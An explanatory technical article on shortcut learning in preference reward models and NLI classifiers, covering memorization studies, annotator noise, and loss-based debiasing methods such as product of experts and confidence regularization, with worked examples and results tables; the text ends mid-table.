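Length was only one of the shortcuts that Verhoeven and colleagues found in July 2026. Their measure is counterfactual memorization, which compares how a model treats a pair when the pair is in its training data and when it is not:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{trained on the pair}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

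Suppose the model gives the human choice an average probability of 0.95 after training on a pair and 0.90 without training on it. The difference is only 0.05 because the model can already predict this choice from what it learned on other pairs. If the figures are 0.90 and 0.40, the other pairs lead the model to favor the rejected response, and it has had to memorize the answer.

Estimating the two averages takes many training runs. Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset, with every pair in 20 subsets and missing from five. They held out all of a user's pairs together, which kept a model from learning a user's taste from that user's other choices.

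The researchers used two datasets of conversations in which users judged the responses to their own prompts. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, who rated responses from 1 to 100. At the start of each conversation, the responses could come from any of 21 language models. The part of Community that they used has 137,000 pairs, with all responses from a single language model. To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, the researchers described each pair by information about the user and by differences between its responses in features such as length, emotion and politeness. They then trained a small network to predict memorization from these descriptions.

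The reward models memorized easy pairs more than difficult ones. When a user had rated one response far above the other, training on the pair raised the model's confidence a lot, but the model was hardly better at recognizing such pairs when they were new. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since an ideal model would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorize the difficult ones. On PRISM, the training loss partly explains the finding, because it included the size of the user's rating difference. The pattern also appeared on Community, whose loss had no such term, although the researchers had to estimate the rating differences there from cases where several users saw the same prompt.

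On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, so they must have learned to recognize their styles. They gave high scores to the language models that users liked best and did badly on new pairs in which a popular model's response lost. Some of this is reasonable, since better language models write better answers, but a reward model that relies on the source will fail when a usually better model gives the worse answer. Reward models may also get this kind of bias from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found that they score text from that base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after separating the reward models by training data.

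On Community, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized a trait of the users through their prompts and choices. This would be an artifact of data collection, but the models could also have done worse because these users had different preferences or chose less consistently.

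Length and compliance behaved more like the shortcuts in NLI. The models gave high scores to long, complex responses and to responses that did what the user asked, and these features affected scores on new pairs more than on training pairs. When people chose a short answer or, on PRISM, a refusal, the models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. In some of the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs, the chosen response was a single word.

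The main experiments used a small, 1-billion-parameter backbone. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, which memorized slightly more and gave much the same ranking of features. They draw no conclusion about backbones above 10 billion parameters. They also trained for three rounds, although accuracy on held-out data was best after one, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorization.

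### The first half of a response

Another partial-input test hides part of the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the opening part of every response in three preference datasets and trained reward models with a 2-billion-parameter backbone on the truncated data. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Whole response | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
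|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Training on half of each response matched or nearly matched training on the full data, and on RLHFlow it did better. However, accuracy in some categories changed much more than overall accuracy. On Skywork, cutting responses to 40% of their length raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81% and lowered it on ordinary chat from 81% to 70%.

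Not all of this is evidence of a shortcut. Qi and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The first sentence of each response states its answer, so a reader can stop there and still choose correctly. But cutting every response by the same percentage leaves the length shortcut intact, since a response that was twice as long as its rival is still twice as long after both lose half. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

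### How much do annotators agree?

Preference labels are also noisier than NLI labels, and any comparison has to allow for that. Agreement was 89% for SNLI and about 73% for InstructGPT, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 76% for summaries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which researchers worked closely with their annotators and agreed with them 77% of the time. In an earlier project, agreement was 38% or 46%, depending on the task, but annotators were choosing among four responses, so guessing would give 25%.

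Annotator agreement looks no better in some newer datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for a dataset with four annotators per pair and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Much of the disagreement may concern pairs that are nearly tied. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs and allowed both groups to call a tie. The two groups gave the same judgment on 70% of pairs and opposite judgments on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie and the other saw a winner. When annotators have to pick a winner in such cases, length or formatting could easily decide their choice.

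Random labeling errors make a shortcut look weaker than it is. Suppose every pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 16% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on about 73% of pairs, and even a perfect reward model will match only 84% of the labels. A response-only model that finds the better response 70% of the time will match only about 64% of them. Noise also seems to vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If the last estimate is right, SHP's labels are barely better than chance. The same response-only score could therefore reflect shortcuts of different strengths in two datasets.

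*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models were fairly robust to random label noise. Randomly swapping chosen and rejected responses moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, swapping 30% of the labels even made the probabilities better calibrated, cutting the average calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09.

Errors that lean in one direction are more worrying than random ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no stable preference, while others read a word like "helpful" differently, as informative, supportive or practical. In their analysis of two datasets, one of them PRISM, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. Purely random errors would mostly have cancelled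 out. For example, if inconsistent annotators tend to pick the longer response, their choices will raise the score of a response-only model and look like a real preference.

Noise also makes the findings on memorization harder to interpret. A model can memorize a random label even though it cannot predict that label from other pairs, so a careless choice and a sensible exception to the length rule can both show high counterfactual memorization.

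## How do methods for removing a known bias work?

Once researchers have identified a shortcut, they can leave the data unchanged and adjust the training so that a model gains less from using the shortcut. The best-known methods date from 2019 and 2020, when BERT was the usual main model. These methods change only the loss or the training targets, so a developer can apply the same formulas to a much larger network.

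### The shared recipe

Nearly all of these methods correct the main model with the help of a deliberately limited one:

1. Train a bias-only model on features that reveal the shortcut and, ideally, nothing else.
2. Freeze it and record the probability it gives to each label on every training example.
3. Train the main model on the full input, with a loss that depends on those probabilities.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

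For shortcuts in the hypothesis, the bias-only model is a partial-input baseline. For the word-overlap rule behind HANS, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave the bias-only model features that describe how many words the two sentences share. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a bias-only model on sentence lengths alone. It labelled 41.3% of MultiNLI's mismatched development set correctly, about six percentage points better than always giving the most common label.

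Suppose every word of a hypothesis also appears in its premise. Based on this overlap, the bias-only model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities $b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. Early in training, the main model gives them $p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. The ordinary loss is minus the log of the main model's probability for the true label $y$, which is 0.92 if the pair is an entailment and 1.20 if it is neutral.

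The gradient shows what the main model would learn from the pair. A classifier computes one score per label and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that label's score is $p_k - 1$ if the label is the true one and $p_k$ otherwise. Training moves against the gradient, so the push on the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction is (+0.6, −0.3, −0.3) if the pair is an entailment and (−0.4, +0.7, −0.3) if it is neutral.

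### Giving easy examples less weight

The simplest correction multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias-only probability of its true label:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)\,\log p_y.$$

Clark and colleagues used this reweighting as a baseline. If the example pair is an entailment, its weight is 0.2 and its loss falls from 0.92 to 0.18. If it is neutral, its weight is 0.9 and its loss falls only from 1.20 to 1.08. The gradients shrink by the same factors but keep their direction. Liu and colleagues also divided the weighted loss by the sum of the weights in each training batch, so only the relative weights matter.

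Reweighting needs some examples on which the bias-only model does badly. Clark and colleagues showed this by starting every MultiNLI hypothesis with a token that stood for one of the three labels and matched the true label only 3% of the time. A model could use the token to rule out one label but not to choose between the other two. The bias-only model therefore gave the true label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting did little.

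Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, proposed a stronger version, debiased focal loss:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

They set $\gamma$ to 2, which gives the example a weight of 0.04 as an entailment and 0.81 as a neutral pair. A $\gamma$ of 1 gives the weights that Clark and colleagues used, and a $\gamma$ of 0 gives the ordinary loss. (Their paper prints the formula without the minus sign. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) restates it correctly.)

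Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also changed the recipe by training both models at the same time. The bias-only model could share the main model's sentence encoder, but its loss did not update the encoder, because that would have taught the main model the shortcut.

The names of these methods can be misleading. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) describes a reweighting method but calls it product of experts. A pair's weight falls as the bias-only model's highest probability rises, whichever label is true. The example pair would get the same weight whether its true label was entailment or neutral, so the method also downweights pairs that contradict the shortcut.

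### Multiplying the two predictions

In a product of experts, the main model's loss depends on a combined prediction:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The products for the example are 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03, which add up to 0.38, so the combined prediction is (0.84, 0.08, 0.08). If the pair is an entailment, the loss falls from 0.92 to 0.17, because the bias-only model already gives that label most of the probability. If the pair is neutral, the loss rises from 1.20 to 2.54.

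The push on each score now depends on $\hat p$ instead of $p$. It is (+0.16, −0.08, −0.08) for an entailment and (−0.84, +0.92, −0.08) for a neutral pair. Reweighting can only shrink a push, but when the shortcut points to the wrong label, the product more than doubles the push against that label, from 0.4 to 0.84.

If the bias-only model gives the true label a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, so the main model learns almost nothing from the example. If the bias-only model gives all labels the same probability, the product equals the main model's prediction, so training proceeds as usual.

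He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, reached the same formula from another direction. They freeze the bias-only model, add its scores to those of the main model, and train the main model to supply what is missing, which they call the residual. Adding scores before a softmax is equivalent to multiplying probabilities after it, so the loss for the example is again 0.17 or 2.54. Written out, it is

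$$L = -\log p_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_k b_k\,p_k.$$

The middle term does not involve the main model, so the last term is the only difference from ordinary training. It contains the overlap between the two predictions, which is 0.38 here. Training lowers this overlap by moving the main model's probability away from labels the bias-only model rates as likely. If the main model's prediction changed to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the overlap would fall to 0.24.

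To handle several known biases, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the main model's prediction by those of several bias-only models. This works best when each bias-only model captures something different. Suppose the main model gives entailment a probability of 0.4, and two bias-only models that both detect word overlap each give entailment 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. Including the second bias-only model raises the combined probability of entailment from 0.84 to 0.98, although it adds no new evidence.

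### Learning when to trust the bias-only model

A shortcut may be reliable on some examples and useless on others, and the main model may be able to distinguish the two. Clark and colleagues tested this with another artificial token at the start of each hypothesis. On 80% of the training examples, the token matched the label nine times out of ten, and on the rest it was random. A marker at the end of the hypothesis identified the random cases, but the bias-only model received only the first token.

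The product of experts overcorrected. When the marker showed that the token was random, the main model gave the label named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%. During training, the main model had learned to cancel the bias-only model's mistaken contribution, and it kept making that correction at test time, when the bias-only model was no longer used.

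Their solution, called learned-mixin, adds a gate $g(x)$ that sets how much the bias-only model contributes to each example:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last internal state and $w$ is a vector learned with the model's other weights. The gate cannot be negative, so the main model cannot reverse the bias. A gate of 0 returns the example to ordinary training, with 0.40 for entailment. A gate of 1 gives the plain product, 0.84, and a gate of 2 gives 0.98. In the test with the marker, the gate went to zero when the token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The label named by the random token got 34.5%.

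The gate also gives the main model a way to escape the correction. It can learn the shortcut itself and set the gate to zero everywhere, and Clark and colleagues saw this happen on some datasets. They therefore added a penalty to the loss,

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the example, the entropy is 1.10 with a gate of 0, 0.64 with a gate of 1 and 0.16 with a gate of 2. The penalty thus rewards a larger gate. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult, because the method assumes that no out-of-distribution data are available during training. Clark and colleagues chose it on the test set, which makes their results with the penalty look somewhat better than a developer could expect.

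### Softening the target

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, objected that weighting and multiplying both reduce what a model learns from examples that fit a shortcut. Their method, confidence regularization, keeps every example at full weight but trains the model to be less certain on the biased ones.

They first train a teacher, a model of the same design as the main model, in the ordinary way. They then soften its prediction $q$ on each example by an amount that depends on the bias-only probability of the true label, and train the main model to match the softened target $t$:

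$$t_k = \frac{q_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k.$$

Suppose the teacher has learned the shortcut and assigns the example pair the probabilities (0.84, 0.08, 0.08). If the pair is an entailment, the exponent is 0.2, which lowers the target for entailment to 0.45 and raises the other two targets to 0.28 each. The push on each score is the target minus the main model's probability, so it raises the entailment score when the model's probability for entailment is below 0.45 and lowers the score when the probability is above 0.45.

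If the pair is neutral, the exponent is 0.9 and the target is (0.81, 0.10, 0.10). The teacher's mistake passes to the main model almost unchanged, because the formula barely softens the teacher's prediction when the bias-only model is wrong. The method works as intended only if the teacher has learned such exceptions from the training data. If the teacher instead gave (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the target would be (0.06, 0.87, 0.06).

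The softening has no settings to tune, and a developer can compute all the targets before training the main model. But the teacher has to be fully trained first, so it is hard to train all the models together, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* points out.

### What would each method learn?

The losses and pushes describe one training step. To see where training would end up, one needs an assumption about how the shortcut relates to everything else in the input. Clark and colleagues split the input $x$ into the shortcut features, $x_{\text{bias}}$, and the rest, $x_{\text{rest}}$. Bayes' rule gives

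$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x_{\text{rest}})\,P(x_{\text{bias}} \mid y, x_{\text{rest}}).$$

They then assume that, once the label is known, the rest of the input carries no further information about the shortcut features. This allows one to drop $x_{\text{rest}}$ from the last factor. Applying Bayes' rule again gives

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x_{\text{rest}})\,P(y \mid x_{\text{bias}})}{P(y)}.$$

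In MultiNLI, the three labels are equally common, so $P(y)$ is constant and cancels in normalization. The bias-only model estimates $P(y \mid x_{\text{bias}})$. Training fits the product of the two models' probabilities to the data, which leaves the main model to learn $P(y \mid x_{\text{rest}})$.

Now suppose the intended features of the example pair support (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the overlap supports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Among many pairs with these features, 84% will be entailments and 8% will have each of the other labels. If a method succeeds, the model should learn to predict 0.40 for entailment. The table gives the push on the entailment score at the current prediction and the entailment probability where training would settle, given unlimited data and a teacher that predicts (0.84, 0.08, 0.08).

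| Method | Push if the pair is an entailment | Push if the pair is neutral | Final probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Reweighting by $1-b_y$ | +0.12 | −0.36 | 0.54 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | +0.02 | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Product of experts, residual fitting | +0.16 | −0.84 | 0.40 |
| Confidence regularization | +0.05 | +0.41 | 0.50 |

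Reweighting removes only part of the bias, while focal loss overcorrects and makes entailment the least likely label. Other values of $b$ would change the figures, but neither weight undoes the bias exactly. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a weight of $1/b_y$ would have the same optimum as the product. But that weight can be very large. If the bias-only model gives an example's label a probability of 0.01, the example counts a hundred times, even if the label is wrong.

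Learned-mixin's optimum depends on the gate. In the example, the final probability of entailment would be 0.84 with a gate of 0, 0.40 with a gate of 1 and 0.08 with a gate of 2.

### Does the bias-only model capture only the shortcut?

The derivation assumes that the bias-only model has learned only the shortcut, which is doubtful for some models researchers have used. One bias-only model in He and colleagues' study, which adds up each sentence's word vectors and ignores word order, labelled 81.2% of SNLI correctly. A model this accurate has presumably learned a lot about entailment, and He and colleagues accept that its success is not all due to bias. Dividing out its predictions therefore removes some of what the main model should learn.

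When a hypothesis-only model labels an example correctly, the main model may still have solved it differently. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MultiNLI examples that both an ordinary BERT and a hypothesis-only BERT labelled correctly. They removed one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. In 32% of these examples, the two models relied on clearly different words. In one case, the hypothesis-only BERT relied mostly on "never", while the ordinary BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis.

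The share ranged from about a third to a half with another dataset and another kind of bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving all such examples less weight wastes training data. They also point out that a model that ignores one shortcut may be using another.

### Are its probabilities accurate?

How much bias the product removes depends on the bias-only model's probabilities, so that model has to be calibrated, meaning that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%. Suppose the bias-only model in the example is overconfident and gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Its preferred label is the same, but the main model would now learn to give entailment a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.40.

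For tasks with two labels, Xiong and colleagues prove that once the bias-only model's calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, a larger error makes the main model agree less often with the label that the intended features support. They also prove that the main model departs from the best in-distribution prediction exactly when the bias-only model gives that prediction more probability than the full input justifies. The example shows the same effect with three labels. The bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, more than the 0.84 that the full input supports, and entailment drops from first place to last.

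The bias-only models that earlier researchers used had calibration errors. The word-overlap model on MultiNLI was overconfident, with an average error of 9.8 percentage points, and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident, with an average error of 3.0 points. One possible cause of overconfidence is overfitting, since the bias-only model scores the same examples it was trained on.

One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the bias-only model's scores by a number chosen to make its probabilities fit the labels. A temperature of 1.39 would turn (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) back into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The temperature acts like a learned-mixin gate with the same value for every example, but it depends only on how well the bias-only model fits the data, so training the main model cannot change it to weaken the correction. A more flexible method, Dirichlet calibration, cut the overlap model's error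 from 9.8 to 4.5 points. In most of Xiong and colleagues' experiments, calibration also improved the main model's results on challenge sets.

### The product for preference pairs

A preference pair has two possible labels, so the product becomes simpler. As before, $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Write $\Delta s$ for the same gap under a bias-only model, such as one that sees only length. The two models give the recorded choice the probabilities $\sigma(\Delta r)$ and $\sigma(\Delta s)$. Multiplying and rescaling gives

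$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)\,\sigma(\Delta s)}{\sigma(\Delta r)\,\sigma(\Delta s) + \sigma(-\Delta r)\,\sigma(-\Delta s)} = \sigma(\Delta r + \Delta s),$$

because $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta r + \Delta s).$$

The factor $P(y)$ drops out here too, because the two responses are in arbitrary order and, before anyone reads them, each is equally likely to be chosen.

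The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap $\Delta r$ has size $1 - \sigma(\Delta r + \Delta s)$, where $\Delta s$ is the bias gap. With a reward gap of 0.5 and no bias term, this factor is 0.38. If length favours the chosen response with a bias gap of +1.5, the factor falls to 0.12, so the reward model learns little from the pair. If length favours the rejected response with a bias gap of −1.5, the factor rises to 0.73. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the factor in the ordinary loss as a form of hard-example mining. The bias term changes which examples count as hard. Reweighting the ordinary loss by $1 - \sigma(\Delta s)$ would instead give factors of 0.07 and 0.31 in these two cases, both below 0.38.

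A bias gap of 1.5 means length alone predicts the choice with 82% probability. In the datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, length predicted the choice only slightly better than chance. If the longer response wins 55% of the time, a calibrated bias gap is 0.2, and the factors become 0.33 and 0.43, close to the 0.38 of ordinary training. The correction could then be too weak for the bias the reward model develops, although pairs with very different lengths may have larger bias gaps.

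Statisticians have long added such terms to the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives the example of home advantage in sport, a factor specific to the contest rather than the competitor. Chatbot leaderboards treat style in the same way. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the probability that one model beats another depends on the gap between their ratings plus a term for differences in length, headers, lists and bold text. Arena.ai, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, has used style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to a French leaderboard, warns against treating the corrected rating as a measure of skill alone.

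Leaderboards can estimate the ratings and the style term together because each chatbot has only one rating, which cannot change with the length of each answer. A reward model, however, takes each response as input, so its score can depend on length. If it trains together with a bias-only model, the loss determines only the sum $\Delta r + \Delta s$, not how much of it to attribute to length. Freezing a bias-only model that has already learned the length effect removes this ambiguity. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) instead train both models together and try to confine the bias-only model to length by making it smaller, training it faster and adding noise to its input.

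### When the bias feature also carries quality

Longer responses may win partly because they are better, and the product cannot separate this legitimate part of the length effect from the rest.

Suppose annotators care only about quality, and the longer response wins 73% of the time because it usually contains more useful information. A calibrated length-only model then scores the longer response higher by 1, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If two responses with the same difference in length are equally good, annotators split evenly between them. The two models' score differences must then sum to 0, so the reward model learns to score the longer response lower by 1. Once the length-only model is removed, the reward model predicts that the shorter response wins 73% of the time, although annotators had no preference for short responses.

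In a different dataset, length and quality could be unrelated, and annotators could still choose the longer answer 73% of the time because long answers impress them. The correction would then be about right. The length-only model would be the same in both datasets, so a developer cannot use its output to tell which situation applies. The correction assumes that length and quality are independent given the label. The first dataset breaks this assumption because a long response is more likely to be good even among chosen responses.

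*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) has the same difficulty. It trains a small model to predict the reward from length, then penalizes the reward model for any correlation with that prediction. If longer responses are better on average, removing the correlation also removes part of the quality signal.

The value of length also depends on the prompt. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, and annotators choose the shorter response 82% of the time. A length-only model trained on all prompts may still favour the longer response by 1.5. To match the annotators' preference, the combined gap must be −1.5, so the reward model has to learn −3, twice the strength of that preference. Clark and colleagues' marker caused the same kind of overcorrection. A gate that reads the prompt could turn the length term off for such requests, and *CoLD* (2025) lists a method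 that combines separate length and quality rewards differently for each query. But the reward model would then learn when to treat length as bias from the preference labels, and training on those labels favours predicting the annotators' choices, whatever the reasons for them.

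## What did debiasing cost in NLI, and how far did its gains reach?

Debiasing methods usually improved accuracy on the challenge sets they targeted, and usually reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. On BERT, the best of them raised accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, by seven to ten points and lost at most about two points on MultiNLI. The gains were much less reliable on other biases and other datasets. Nearly all of these results date from 2019 to 2023 and come from models that are now obsolete, so they show how the methods behaved but are of little use for estimating current NLI accuracy.

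### Accuracy before and after

Clark et al. and Utama et al. both trained models on MultiNLI, corrected for word overlap, and tested on HANS. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ± figures are standard deviations over five training runs. Clark et al. reported no measure of spread.

| Study and backbone | Method | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, recurrent network | Ordinary training | 78.7 | 50.6 |
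| | Reweighting | 77.0 | 52.9 |
| | Product of experts | 76.6 | 53.7 |
| | Learned-mixin | 78.1 | 51.7 |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| Clark and colleagues, BERT base | Ordinary training | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| | Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| | Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 |
| Utama and colleagues, BERT base | Ordinary training | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 61.1 ± 1.1 |
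| | Product of experts | 1.6 points lower (test set) | 69.2 ± 2.6 |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | slightly lower | 64.9 ± 2.4 |
| | Confidence regularization | 84.3 ± 0.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |

Confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS as much as the product of experts did, while keeping BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI. Utama and colleagues report the HANS gain as 7 points, although the averages in their table differ by 8. Almost all of the gain came from two of the three HANS rules. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on the subsequence cases and from 57.9% to 67.2% on the constituent cases, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on the lexical overlap cases.

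The backbone made a large difference. The recurrent network gained at most three points on HANS, where it stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, and lost up to four points on MultiNLI.

The loss in accuracy also depended on the targeted bias. When Utama and colleagues corrected for shortcuts in the hypothesis instead of word overlap, learned-mixin lost 3.8 points on MultiNLI's development set, product-of-experts lost 0.8, and confidence regularization lost nothing. On the "hard" subset, which leaves out examples that a hypothesis-only model can solve, learned-mixin gained 2.4 points, product-of-experts gained 3.0, and confidence regularization gained the least, at 1.5.

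The trade-off persisted in later methods. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a new method with published results for BERT base. The new method had the highest HANS accuracy, 72.6%, but scored 82.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training.

### Why ignoring a shortcut costs accuracy

Suppose a task has two labels, and the intended feature determines the label for 70% of examples. For the other 30%, it gives no information, but a shortcut is right 80% of the time. A model that uses the shortcut on that 30% gets 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94% right overall. On a challenge set that reverses the shortcut, making it right only 20% of the time, the same model gets 76%. A model that guesses at random on that 30% gets 85% on both sets.

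| What the model does on the unsettled 30% | In-distribution | Shortcut reversed | Shortcut right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortcut | 94% | 76% | 85% |
| Guesses | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Does the opposite of the shortcut | 76% | 94% | 85% |

A model that stops using the shortcut loses nine points where the shortcut holds and gains nine where it is reversed. The loss can occur even when training works as intended, because the shortcut was informative about the in-distribution examples. A model can avoid the loss only by finding another way to classify those examples.

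In this example, the product of experts and reweighting by one minus the bias-only probability of the true label both teach the main model to guess. Under reweighting, the 80% of unsettled examples where the shortcut's answer is right each get a weight of 0.2, and the 20% where it is wrong each get a weight of 0.8, so the two labels carry equal total weight.

Confidence regularization has a different effect. If the teacher gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 80%, the softened targets give it about 61% on average. The main model becomes less certain but still chooses that answer, so its accuracy stays at 94% and 76%. This may partly explain why the method kept its accuracy on MultiNLI.

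This does not explain the gain on HANS. The overlap rule is right on half of the HANS examples, as it is in the last column, where all three models score the same. Replacing the rule with guesses would therefore not raise the average score. Either the overlap rule must have been overriding other evidence that BERT could use, such as word order, or debiased training must have helped BERT learn to use such evidence. The gain would be a real improvement in either case.

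Utama and colleagues found that the product's losses on MultiNLI came largely from examples the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored BERT's ordinary accuracy but also its poor result on HANS, as the example would predict. Utama and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the main model learns too little from these examples when trained in the product. Adding the bias-only model back would restore accuracy in that case too, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

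### Gains on one label and losses on the other

A debiased model can do better on a challenge set just by giving the answer the shortcut predicts less often. This is easiest to see on a related task, deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates. In the challenge set for this task, PAWS, the questions in each pair share most of their words, but most pairs are not duplicates. Utama and colleagues reported accuracy separately for duplicates and non-duplicates.

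| Method | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.9% | 9.8% | 53.4% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% | 60.5% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 69.7% | 51.7% | 60.7% |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0% | 19.8% | 55.4% |

The product of experts gained 40 points of accuracy on non-duplicates but lost 26 on duplicates, and its average accuracy was only ten points better than guessing. Its accuracy on duplicates also fell in-distribution, from 88.4% to 80.8%.

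Confidence regularization also did worse on the same in-distribution duplicates, losing 3.4 points. Word overlap is a much stronger shortcut in the Quora data than in MultiNLI. The bias-only model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the Quora training examples, compared with 12% for MultiNLI. Utama and colleagues suspect that the model had too few examples without the bias to learn from, since the softened targets for most of the others were close to uniform.

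On HANS, too, average accuracy can hide large differences between the labels. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports accuracy for each label over six training runs. Its bias-only model was a very small network instead of a list of overlap features. The main model was BERT base, and the correction was again the product of experts. One version used the product's loss alone, and another added the ordinary loss.

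| | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, average | MultiNLI (mismatched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product loss alone | 81.1% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 81.2% |
| Product loss plus ordinary loss | 94.5% | 41.3% | 67.9% | 83.5% |

The two versions have the same HANS average, but the second still follows the overlap rule much more often. Comparing them only on MultiNLI accuracy and the HANS average would make the second look better. Ordinary BERT scored 99.4% on the entailment half of HANS and 84.9% on MultiNLI.

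### Correcting one bias can worsen another

Liu and colleagues tested corrections for three biases on a wide range of test sets. They trained BERT base on MultiNLI, with bias-only models for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. The scores are medians of three runs, except in the last row, which shows a combination of models. The column for hypothesis artifacts covers MultiNLI examples on which surface patterns in the hypothesis point to the wrong label. The column for length shows accuracy when the two sentences differ greatly in length, and the column for other NLI data shows an average over four general test sets.

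| Correction | Hypothesis artifacts | Overlap (HANS) | Length | Other NLI data | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 63.8 | 82.2 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Overlap, reweighting | 70.6 | 69.2 | 82.3 | 56.8 | 84.2 |
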